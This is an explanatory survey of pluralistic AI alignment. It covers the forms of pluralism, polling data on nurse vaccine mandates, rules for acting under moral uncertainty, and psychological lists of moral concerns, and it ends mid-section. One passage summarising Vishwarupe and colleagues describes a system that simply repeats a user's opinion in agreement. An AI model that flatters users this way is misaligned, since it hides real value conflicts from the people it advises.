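# Which moral perspectives a pluralistic AI system should represent, and what moral psychology says about them

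## What it means for an AI system to represent several moral perspectives

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Because people hold different values, pluralistic alignment aims to design a system that reflects several human moral outlooks instead of one. Designers have to choose which outlooks to include, and how many. They could draw on philosophers' ethical theories, the kinds of moral concern that psychologists have tried to measure, the opinions of whole populations, or the values that individuals state when asked. Which of these they need depends largely on what the system will do with them.

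Most of the research is about language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write text. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to respond to. After the model has learned to predict text, developers shape how it responds through further training, called post-training.

### Why a single target is in dispute

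A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The second model combines ratings from people who disagree into a single score. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats human variation as noise when it is information. If 60 of 100 raters favour one side of a moral question, fitting the average can produce a model that reflects only the majority's view. Sorensen later told a Stanford class that most alignment work assumes a single target without stating the assumption (Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*).

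*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) acknowledges that developers could aggregate feedback in ways that preserve disagreement instead of averaging it this way. It attributes the averaging to commercial deployment, which tends to smooth out differences because it favours products that are consistent and easy to scale.

Better aggregation would not satisfy everyone, though. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, so there is no correct ranking of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses this to argue against any single alignment target. A system that has discarded every option that does worse on some value and better on none must still choose among the rest. It can do so only by applying hidden weights, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or handing each decision back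 to a person. If Berlin is right, a system that represents five perspectives faces the same choice when it has to act as a system that represents one. The argument favours pluralism most clearly where the system advises and a person decides.

Sorensen and colleagues also give reasons that do not depend on Berlin: users want to customise systems, exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and many societies value accepting competing values for its own sake. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, focus on conversation. In their view, a system should keep a real conflict of values visible, and it fails to do so when it simply repeats a user's opinion in agreement.

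Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think pluralism is dangerous as a main directive. They argue that human values have produced failed states and extreme inequality as well as thriving societies, so developers should train AI to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only beyond those standards. Sorensen and colleagues also set limits, since they exclude unreasonable answers and allow restrictions for safety. The two sides disagree about where the limits should be and what they should allow. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) observes that pluralistic approaches replace one contested target with many.

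### Three forms of pluralism and one question

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three things that a pluralistic system might do: cover the range of reasonable answers, adopt an outlook on request, or match the spread of answers in a population. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) still use this division to organise their surveys of the field. The second survey covers work public by mid-October 2026.

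The differences between moral perspectives are easier to see in a single question, such as whether a hospital should require its nurses to be vaccinated. Medical facts are relevant but don't settle the question, and people who accept the same facts still disagree.

A response shows **Overton pluralism** when it includes every reasonable answer to a question. The set of these answers is the question's Overton window, named after the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it.

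If asked about the nurses, such a system might say that the hospital could require all of them to be vaccinated, because its patients are already vulnerable; require vaccination only for nurses who deal with the public; or let each nurse decide, because compulsion may deepen mistrust. It would give the reasons for each option without recommending one.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again on which groups of answers are reasonable. They acknowledge the danger of false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one, and suggest that a system could state how much support each answer has. Wu and Bodhwani say that evaluation needs two numbers. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the response includes, and validity is the share of views in the response that people support.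 A system could raise its coverage by generating more positions, but its validity would fall if people didn't support them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, which compares a model's answers with viewpoints drawn from human participants.

**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from whatever outlook the prompt specifies. For example, a user might ask whether a hospital should require its nurses to be vaccinated. If the prompt specifies the outlook of a hospital that ranks patients' safety above its staff's freedom to choose, the system answers yes, with exemptions only for nurses for whom the vaccine is medically unsafe. If it specifies the outlook of someone who believes that no employer may decide what goes into a worker's body, the system answers no, however well the vaccine works.

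"Faithfully" is the hard part of the definition, because a model can change its answer in response to a label while drawing on a stereotype of the people concerned. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evaluators to check whether the prompt moves the model closer to independent evidence about the outlook, not just away from its default. A correct verdict can also be misleading, since a model steered to the hospital's policy might say yes only because it would have said yes anyway. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. In one domain, the models' outputs were similarly accurate even though the models differed greatly in how closely their process followed the policy.

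**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as some population gives it. For the hospital question, one such population is US nurses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The American Nurses Association surveyed 4,912 of them in July 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most nurses vaccinated, support mandates* (2021). Fierce Healthcare reported that 59% favoured letting workplaces require vaccination, 29% opposed it, and 12% supported it only for employees who face the public. A system matched to those nurses would answer "yes", "no" and "only for public-facing staff" in the same proportions.

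The target changes with the population surveyed. The University of Michigan's *Majority of older adults say health care workers should have to get COVID-19 vaccine* reports that among Americans aged 50 to 80 in August 2021, 61% said that all health care workers should definitely have to get the vaccine, 19% said probably and 20% said no. The target also depends on the wording of the question. In a Kaiser Family Foundation poll covered by McKnight's Senior Living, 62% wanted a requirement for healthcare workers, but only 48% supported employers in general making vaccination a condition of employment. All of these figures concern one vaccine during one emergency, so they would be a poor target for a system answering a question about influenza today.

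Researchers measure the match as a distance between two distributions. The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If a model answers yes 70% of the time, no 30%, and never mentions public-facing staff, its distance from the nurses is (0.11 + 0.01 + 0.12) / 2, or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fit looks good even though the model omits an opinion that about one nurse in eight holds, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend separate checks for missing answers. They also show that a model can get the overall share exactly right while making large errors about each group. Suppose two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps these probabilities. Its overall figure is still the correct 0.5, but its figure for each group is off by 0.6.

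Post-training may work against this form of pluralism. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards giving answers in the proportions in which people write them, but training for high ratings does not. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after post-training with survey answers from real populations, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 in Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2. It barely changed for GPT-3 (0.40 to 0.42), whose answers to a personality questionnaire became closer to people's after post-training. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds many studies that audit misalignment but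 few that try to align a model's distribution of answers with a human one.

### Why each form needs its own list

An Overton system needs a different list of answers for each question, and the length of that list depends on how many reasonable positions people hold. A list of moral theories or concerns can help to generate those positions, but the two lists may differ in length. For example, two theories that both favour vaccination give two reasons for the same answer.

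A steerable system needs a list of outlooks to adopt, and developers must choose that list, and decide which outlooks to refuse, before they know what questions the system will be asked. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories oversimplify the people they describe, which favors a longer list of narrower outlooks. But narrower outlooks require more evidence. Wu and Bodhwani note that each further division of a population leaves fewer respondents in each group, and that a model may then show differences between groups that actually agree.

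For a distributional system, the list consists of a population, its possible answers and the share of people who give each one. Counting mistakes do the most damage in this kind of system. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if a designer builds the distribution by mixing several component perspectives with equal weight, splitting one component in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Taking the weights from the population avoids this, but only if the components divide that population properly. Someone who proposes five or seven perspectives therefore needs a stronger justification for that number when the perspectives are weighted and added together than when they serve as prompts for reflection.

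One system may be unable to do all three things at once. If it responds to the nurses' case by setting out every reasonable view, it is not picking a single answer as often as people in the population would. Sorensen and colleagues accept that these two aims can conflict. They recommend different forms for different uses, such as distributional pluralism for simulating survey respondents and tighter control for customer service.

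Comparing answers with survey data also doesn't show what happens when people use the system. A system might cover every view of the nurses' case in its test answers, but a hospital manager using it might still be unable to find the one that matters to her. Wu and Bodhwani want studies of whether users can discover alternative views, steer a system predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. They point to *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* (Poole-Dayan, Fisher and colleagues, July 2026) for such studies.

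### Four things that "perspective" can mean

Sorensen and colleagues' examples of outlooks for a steerable system include groups with a shared culture, philosophical and political schools, and particular values. These are different kinds of things, which is easy to miss when they are all called "perspectives". The word has at least four meanings.

- An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Given the facts of a case, it can deliver a verdict, and Sorensen and colleagues note that a particular framework may permit only one faithful answer to a hard moral question.
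- A psychological dimension is a kind of moral concern, such as care or loyalty, that is supposed to vary separately from other kinds. It delivers no verdict by itself. Care for patients counts in favour of requiring vaccination, and care for a nurse who dreads the side effects counts against.
- A group's outlook is what its members think, and it usually contains disagreement. "The nurses' view" of mandates in 2021 was a split of 59, 29 and 12.
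- A person's view is one individual's answer with that individual's reasons, which may draw on several theories and concerns at once.

Confusing these meanings leads to errors, such as treating a group as a person by giving one confident answer on behalf of nurses, or treating a concern as a theory by trying to derive a decision from loyalty. Wu and Bodhwani call predicting each user's opinion correctly "personalisation" and distinguish it from pluralism, because a system can please every user separately without representing the disagreement among them.

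Wu and Bodhwani's survey also shows which meaning researchers have measured most carefully. They sorted papers by form of pluralism and by the people whose judgments define success: a general population, a country or region, or a social subgroup. Of 70 relevant works, 29 qualified, giving 38 entries because some papers belong in more than one category. Four entries concern Overton pluralism, 16 steerable and 18 distributional. No paper tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. The survey excluded work on abstract perspectives, value profiles or individuals unless it also tested a model against a defined human group. The figures come from one round of coding without a second coder, and Wu and Bodhwani do not present them as a census of the field. The scheme has no category for ethical theories or psychological dimensions as such, so this evidence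 can help establish whether a model represents Japanese respondents accurately, but it is much less useful for deciding whether "loyalty" belongs on the list of perspectives to represent.

### Describing moral judgment and making one

A descriptive claim reports how people judge, while a normative claim states what is right or what somebody ought to do. The claim that 59% of surveyed nurses favoured workplace mandates is descriptive, and it would be true even if mandates were wrong. The claim that hospitals ought to require vaccination is normative, and no poll result is equivalent to it. Sorensen makes the same distinction in the case for pluralism, treating the claim that people's values differ as descriptive and the claim that alignment should support plural values as normative.

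The definitions above easily mix the two kinds of claim. Whether a significant part of the population agrees with an answer is a matter of fact, but someone has to choose how large a part counts as significant and whether to remove a popular answer as unsafe. A steerable system requires a choice about which outlooks to allow, and a distributional system requires one about whose opinions to count. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to question this last choice, asking how a population came to be defined as it is and whose positions that definition makes legible.

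A designer who knew exactly what nurses think would still have to decide how to use that knowledge. Wu and Bodhwani describe several systems that appropriately use the same data in different ways. A tool for estimating opinion should reproduce the 59, 29 and 12 split. A tool for deliberation might give the nurses who object more space than their numbers warrant, and a policy built around fairness might put the worst-served group first. Designers make such a choice even if they don't state it, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether facts about moral judgment can justify it.

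## Ethical theories as the perspectives to represent

A designer who doesn't know which moral view is correct has a reason to build a system around more than one. Ethical theories are the most developed candidates because philosophers have stated them precisely, tested them on difficult cases and revised them in response. Unlike concerns such as care or loyalty, theories also yield verdicts on what to do.

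*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives three reasons to be unsure about ethics. First, ethics is difficult, and one mistake in weighing the arguments can lead to a very different conclusion. Second, equally intelligent and reflective people still disagree about many moral issues. Third, people are overconfident. In research the book cites, people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. That research used questions with checkable answers, so applying it to ethics assumes that people are overconfident there too. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumption is safe because the bias appears in almost every subject where psychologists can measure it.

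MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Susan, a doctor, to argue against the view that the right act is whatever the true theory requires. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte does, she survives with 100. If Susan splits the drug, each survives with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing. Splitting is slightly worse than the best option on either view (98 against 100, or 49 against 50), so a system that followed only one of them would never choose it. But giving everything to one patient risks a grave wrong, so MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan should split the drug, even though she is certain that some other option is better.

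The argument from moral uncertainty only covers views that the designer thinks might be true. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes our own uncertainty about morality from the fact that other people will reach different conclusions. If a designer is convinced that a view is false, her own uncertainty gives her no reason to include it, however many people hold it. So the case for representing ethical theories is strongest when a system has to act or advise on what is right, and weakest when it has to reproduce public opinion.

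### The usual theories and the rival lists of duties

Four families of ethical theory come up most often. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, and its best-known version, utilitarianism, adds up everyone's well-being. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, for instance because they violate a right. Virtue ethics starts from character, so the right act is what an honest, kind or courageous person would do. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

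The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) named much the same families when he sketched a way of combining theories. But philosophers count them differently. PhilPapers' 2020 poll of professional philosophers (*Survey Results*) offered only deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as answers. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) classifies contractualism as a kind of deontology.

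The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought the search for a single principle was a mistake. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to show gratitude, to distribute benefits justly, to help others, to improve oneself, and to avoid harming people. A prima facie duty binds unless another duty outweighs it in a particular case. Ross gave no formula for weighing them. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress later took a similar approach to medical ethics, with four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

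These lists are pluralist in a different way from a list of theories. Someone who is 60% confident in consequentialism and 40% confident in deontology believes that at most one of them is correct, whereas someone who accepts Ross's list believes that all seven duties are real. In the hospital example, non-maleficence and beneficence towards patients favour requiring nurses to be vaccinated, respect for the nurses' autonomy counts against it, and justice raises the question of who bears the burden. A system built on the four principles would be good at making sure the hospital had considered all of this, but it would still need a way to decide how much weight each principle gets.

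### Three ways to combine theories

The simplest rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory that the decision-maker thinks most probable. It doesn't require comparing the theories in any other way.

A second rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, accounts for how much is at stake. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default wherever theories give scores on a common scale, because it treats moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts.

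Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed Bostrom's sketch into a third rule, the moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes or propose compromises, before each casts one vote. They believe that a lottery will then decide the outcome, and that an option with 30% of the votes will have a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority, since a terrible option could win with only a few votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't realize this, although real politicians would.

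The nurses' case shows how the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the hospital has three options and splits its credence between three theories. The consequentialist expects a full requirement to save the most lives. The deontologist thinks compulsory injection seriously violates a nurse's right over her own body, and so cares a great deal about how many nurses the hospital compels. The contractualist thinks that patients could reasonably reject a rule that exposes them to unvaccinated nurses, and that nurses who never meet the public could reasonably reject compulsion. The credences and scores below are invented, and 0 marks each theory's worst option.

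| Theory | Credence | Require all nurses | Require public-facing nurses only | Let each nurse decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 40% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Deontology | 30% | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Contractualism | 30% | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 5.2 | 23.8 | 30 |

If the hospital follows the most credible theory, it requires all its nurses to be vaccinated. Maximising expected choiceworthiness instead leads it to let each nurse decide, because deontology's 100 points, weighted by its 30% credence, outweigh everything else.

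The parliament chooses the middle option. If all the delegates voted for their favourites, the supposed lottery would give a 40% chance of the full requirement and a 30% chance of each alternative. The consequentialists could expect 6.1 points from that, the deontologists 48 and the contractualists 4.6. A deal to vote for the middle option gives them 7, 60 and 10, so every group gains by making it. The deal has to be binding, though, because the consequentialists could expect 8.2 points if they alone broke it.

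Newberry and Ord argue that this kind of outcome favours the parliament, since maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to select extreme options over ones that every theory finds tolerable. The two rules sometimes agree. In Newberry and Ord's example of what a woman called Kira should eat for dinner, both plausibly lead to lentil curry, while following the most credible theory leads to pork pie.

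### What the choice of rule depends on

If the hospital follows the most credible theory, its answer depends on how finely the theories are divided, a problem that MacAskill and colleagues consider fatal. Suppose the hospital realises that its 40% credence in consequentialism covers two versions, with 20% in each, which agree completely about the nurses. The most credible theories are now deontology and contractualism, and the full requirement loses. The other two rules avoid this problem, because two groups of 20 delegates have the same votes as one group of 40. A designer who uses them can worry less about whether to list four theories or fifteen, as long as credence is divided along with the theories.

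Maximising expected choiceworthiness has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how each theory's scores are scaled. The table gives deontology scores of up to 100, but nothing in deontology or consequentialism fixes this number. If we divide the deontologist's scores by ten, her ranking of the options stays the same, but the totals become 5.2, 7.6 and 3, and the hospital should now choose the middle option. If a theory's scores are multiplied by a large enough number, that theory could determine the decision even when the hospital has almost no credence in it. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

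MacAskill and colleagues reply that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that where they aren't, we can put the theories on an equal footing by rescaling their scores to have the same variance. Rescaling the hospital's scores this way also selects the middle option. The parliament avoids the comparison because a theory's power comes only from its number of delegates.

But the parliament's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In pairwise votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so what the hospital should do depends on which pair it considers. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, although they think almost any approach that avoids fanaticism will have it. Having the parliament settle every decision one will ever face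 at once would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result.

Some decisions don't require a vote between ethical theories because the resources at stake can be divided among them. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a bargaining rule that fits the intuition that resources should go to each theory's causes in proportion to its credence, as many philanthropists already do. A hospital could divide its health budget this way, but it is harder to see how it could divide a rule about vaccination.

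### Agents and models that use several theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned these ideas into training algorithms. They credit Bogosian (2017) with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, which included no algorithms or experiments. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They gave each ethical theory its own reward function and assumed that a designer would set the credences, either from her own beliefs or by surveying the people affected. They wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence rather than on the size of its rewards.

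They tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a task, and the algorithm multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory. The theories learn to vote strategically against each other. Variance voting involves no strategic voting. For each action, the algorithm takes a theory's estimate of the action's long-run value, subtracts the theory's average over the available actions, divides by the typical spread of the theory's estimates, and multiplies by the credence. It adds the results across theories, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

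The test environments were small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent could do nothing, redirect the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian scores counted everyone harmed, so pushing was best (−1), redirecting was second (−2), and doing nothing scored −1 for each person on the track. The deontological scores counted only harm that the agent caused: 0 for doing nothing, −1 for redirecting and −4 for pushing. Nash voting almost never redirected the trolley, because it chose the best option under whichever theory had slightly more credence. Variance voting did redirect it when the credences were similar.

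Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever select, worth −300 to the utilitarian and −10 to the deontologist. The agent then left the trolley alone in many cases where it had previously redirected it. The added action had increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrank the utilitarian votes on the other actions. Nash voting was immune to this problem. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that every such voting method will have some flaw of this kind, so Ecoffet and Lehman don't name a best method.

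They also wrote all the scores by hand. An agent in a real hospital would first have to recognise that something counts as a harm, a lie or a violated right, and they leave that to future work.

Recent papers extend this approach. *Accounting for Context (2026)* adjusts the credences to suit the situation. Because the credences must add up to 1, lowering one theory's credence raises another's. *MET (2026)* has a language model choose the rule. The options in its prompt include committing to one framework, comparing several, maximising expected value, and avoiding the most harmful outcome.

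Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that conflicting positions can all be morally acceptable in the same case, and rejects the idea that the problem is uncertainty about which theory is correct. He thinks a credence should represent the weight of a reason, which brings him close to Ross. He proposes a system with two layers. A universal layer learns a "moral threshold" from philosophical literature and from cases where a principle has indefensible results, such as killing one person for organs that would save five. A local layer learns how a particular community weighs the considerations that pass the threshold. The system then tries to satisfy all the competing claims, or to compromise or compensate, before it overrides any of them. For example, if one patient wants a breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse could put a quiet fan beside the first instead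 of opening the window. Because this deliberation is slow, its decisions would also train a faster model.

In the vaccination case, this might mean moving unvaccinated nurses away from the most vulnerable patients, which isn't among the three options in the table. The approach is attractive, but Yaacov describes a design and reports no experiments. The threshold also excludes some positions before deliberation begins. Yaacov would have it exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though he grants that deontology can support the refusal. Whoever sets the threshold would therefore settle one of the main disputes between the theories in advance.

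Aijaz and colleagues built a classifier with a more modest purpose. It reads a description of a moral problem and predicts which ethical theory fits it best. They divided consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics into five subtheories each and collected 30 cases for each subtheory, 450 in all. Most cases came from a collection of people's own accounts on online forums. Where they couldn't find enough, they had the language model DeepSeek write more. They also used DeepSeek to score how far each case leaned towards each of the three schools, and treated its scores as the true values after an expert had compared them with human annotations.

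The classifier combined these scores with a numerical representation of the text and with labels for context, such as the intention behind the act and the severity of its consequences. It picked the right subtheory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Its accuracy was 85.56% without DeepSeek's scores and 77.78% with the text alone. These percentages fit a test set of 90 cases, in which the scores would account for only three extra correct answers. That is weak evidence that structured ethical information improves the classification. Cases that a model wrote to illustrate a theory may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

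Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only label the hospital's problem as sounding like, for example, a matter of rights. It wouldn't show what follows from taking rights seriously, and Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't resolve conflicts between theories.

### Whose theories, and who uses them

The usual set of theories comes mostly from Western philosophy. According to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, the nearly 1,800 respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey were mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, so a designer who took her credences from the survey would be relying on a narrow group. The classifier's fifteen subtheories include no Buddhist or African theory, and Confucian ethics appears as a branch of virtue ethics, alongside Aristotle and the Stoics.

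Defenders can reply that nothing in the method limits it to this set. If disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason for uncertainty, so is disagreement with Buddhist or Confucian thinkers, and the remedy is to add their theories and give them credence. Yaacov's local layer is another way to include religious texts and cultural traditions. Adding theories is the stronger reply because it treats other traditions on equal terms, whereas Yaacov admits local values only if they pass a threshold the system has learned largely from academic philosophy.

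Another objection is that few people reason by theory. A nurse who objects to a mandate is more likely to mention her own body, her employer's record or a colleague's side effects than a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The shortage of forum posts for some of the fifteen subtheories is weak evidence of this too. Defenders can answer that the list is supposed to contain views that might be correct, and that a theory can be correct even if hardly anyone uses it. That answer works for a system that gives moral advice, if facts about how people judge don't settle what is right, but not for a system that has to match the nurses' own answers. A user who asks for a Kantian answer also needs a model that can reason that way.

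Another limit is that a theory may not settle the vaccination question by itself. The table gave each theory one verdict, but a consequentialist could support any of the three options, depending on how well the vaccine prevents transmission and how many nurses would resign. Two of the surveyed nurses could share a theory and still disagree about the mandate. A system that reasons from theories can help a hospital manager see that the consequentialist case depends on the number of resignations while the objection from bodily rights does not, but it can't explain why 29% of the nurses said no.

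## Moral dimensions proposed by psychologists

Moral psychologists start from the judgments people actually make, so their lists may explain the nurses' answers better than ethical theories can. The earliest lists were short. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, held that morality is ultimately about justice. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that girls and women also develop an ethic of care, which doesn't derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) argue in *Moral Foundations Theory* that justice and care still leave out much of what people elsewhere consider moral, such as duties to a group, a tradition or a god.

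A designer could easily repeat this mistake. If she and her colleagues all grew up in secular Western societies, they may think of purity as hygiene and deference to elders as good manners. Their system might then treat a nurse's religious objection to a vaccine as a misunderstanding about risk. A list of moral dimensions based on the moral judgments of a wider range of people can correct for this, which is the main reason to build on psychology.

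*Moral Pluralism*, a set of lecture notes, gives three reasons to think that people have several kinds of moral concern. First, harm and purity seem to have no common measure, yet ordinary judgments involve both. Second, people in regions with a history of infectious disease endorse purity more strongly, which suggests that purity had its own role in evolution. Third, differences in moral concern help to explain attitudes to homosexuality. The notes acknowledge that none of these reasons is decisive. The second is weaker than it looks, because the study behind it found that a history of disease also predicted stronger endorsement of loyalty and authority. This finding is better evidence for separating purity, loyalty and authority from harm and fairness than for treating purity as a separate concern.

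None of this shows that the concerns are good. The psychologist John Jost objected that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could legitimise anything from blind obedience to racism. Graham and colleagues replied that their theory only describes how people judge, but conceded that some of their earlier writing did not clearly separate description from prescription.

### Shweder's three ethics

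The anthropologist Richard Shweder compiled a list of acts that break social norms, including some specific to India, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. He and his colleagues compared the judgments of people in Hyde Park, Illinois, with those of people in Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town. From the way people talked about such acts, Shweder distinguished three ethics:

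- **Autonomy** protects individuals, using ideas such as harm, rights and justice.
- **Community** preserves institutions and social order, using ideas such as duty, respect and loyalty.
- **Divinity** protects what is sacred in each person from degradation, using ideas such as purity, sanctity and sin.

To add a fourth ethic, a researcher would have to find a body of moral talk that doesn't fit any of the three. The method relies on what people say, so it can miss concerns they act on but never mention. The categories are also broad. A nurse's right to refuse a vaccine and a patient's right not to catch a disease from her both fall under autonomy, so the three ethics don't distinguish the two sides of that dispute.

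### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt had worked with Shweder and wanted to connect the anthropology to evolution. He and Craig Joseph looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that biologists could already explain. They compared these concerns to taste receptors, because cuisines vary but all have to appeal to the same few receptors. In moral foundations theory, evolution provides a "first draft" of the moral mind, which culture then revises. Moral intuitions come quickly, and most reasoning comes afterwards to justify them.

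Each of the original five foundations corresponds to a problem that human ancestors faced for a very long time:

- **Care**: protecting children who depend on adults for years.
- **Fairness**: benefiting from partnerships without being cheated.
- **Loyalty**: forming coalitions that hold together against rivals.
- **Authority**: getting along with those above and below in a hierarchy.
- **Sanctity**, or purity: avoiding diseases that spread between people.

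Moral foundations can respond to things other than those they evolved to detect. Care evolved in response to the distress of one's own child, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Similarly, a vending machine that keeps someone's money can trigger the same kind of anger as a person who cheats.

Graham and colleagues set five criteria for adding a foundation. People must commonly apply the concern when they judge others whose behaviour doesn't affect them, and their reaction must be automatic and emotional. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though it needn't be universal. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it, and a good evolutionary model must already exist. Young rhesus monkeys showed this kind of preparedness in an experiment where they learned to fear a plastic snake after a single exposure to a video of another monkey reacting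 fearfully to one. The same procedure with plastic flowers had no effect.

These criteria don't produce a fixed number of foundations, and the theory's proponents don't claim that they do. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a new foundation, or show that two existing ones should be merged or one dropped. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries each won $500: Jost's for liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde's for waste and inefficiency, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's for ownership. Graham and colleagues compare the problem to counting planets, because millions of objects orbit the sun and astronomers have to decide which are important enough to list.

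In 2012 Haidt suggested adding liberty to moral foundations theory as a sixth foundation, to cover people's resentment of those who dominate them. The theory's proponents still treat it as a candidate. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into **equality**, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and **proportionality**, which concerns rewards that match contributions. The original fairness foundation had leaned towards equality, which people on the political left endorse more strongly. "Six foundations" can therefore mean either the original five plus liberty, or the original five with fairness split in two.

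### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, also an anthropologist, wanted a list that follows from a principle. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), he and his colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of situations where the best choice for one person depends on what others do. In many of these situations everyone can gain by cooperating, but something stands in the way. Moral rules, on this theory, are the solutions, so there should be as many kinds of morality as there are kinds of cooperation problem. The main version has seven:

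- **Family values** come from kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the share of genes the two have in common through descent, exceeds the cost to the helper.
- **Group loyalty** comes from coordination, where people gain by acting together but only if the others join in.
- **Reciprocity** comes from exchange, where each side is tempted to take a favour and not return it. People who meet repeatedly can remove the temptation by helping only those who help back.
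- **Bravery** and **deference** both come from contests. Rivals avoid a costly fight if one displays strength and the other gives way.
- **Fairness** comes from dividing a resource between rivals who are equally strong.
- **Property** comes from letting whoever already holds a resource keep it.

The derivation of property shows how this works. Suppose two people want something worth 4 to each of them, and the loser of a fight is worse off by 10. If both fight, each wins half the time, so each gets (4 − 10) / 2, or −3, on average. If only one will fight, that person gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither will fight, they share it and get 2 each. Now suppose everyone fights for what they hold and gives way when someone else is the holder. Nobody fights, and a person who is the holder half the time gets 4 as holder and 0 as challenger, an average of 2. Someone who always fought would get 4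 as holder and −3 as challenger, an average of 0.5. Someone who never fought would get 2 as holder and 0 as challenger, an average of 1. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so respect for possession can last without anyone enforcing it.

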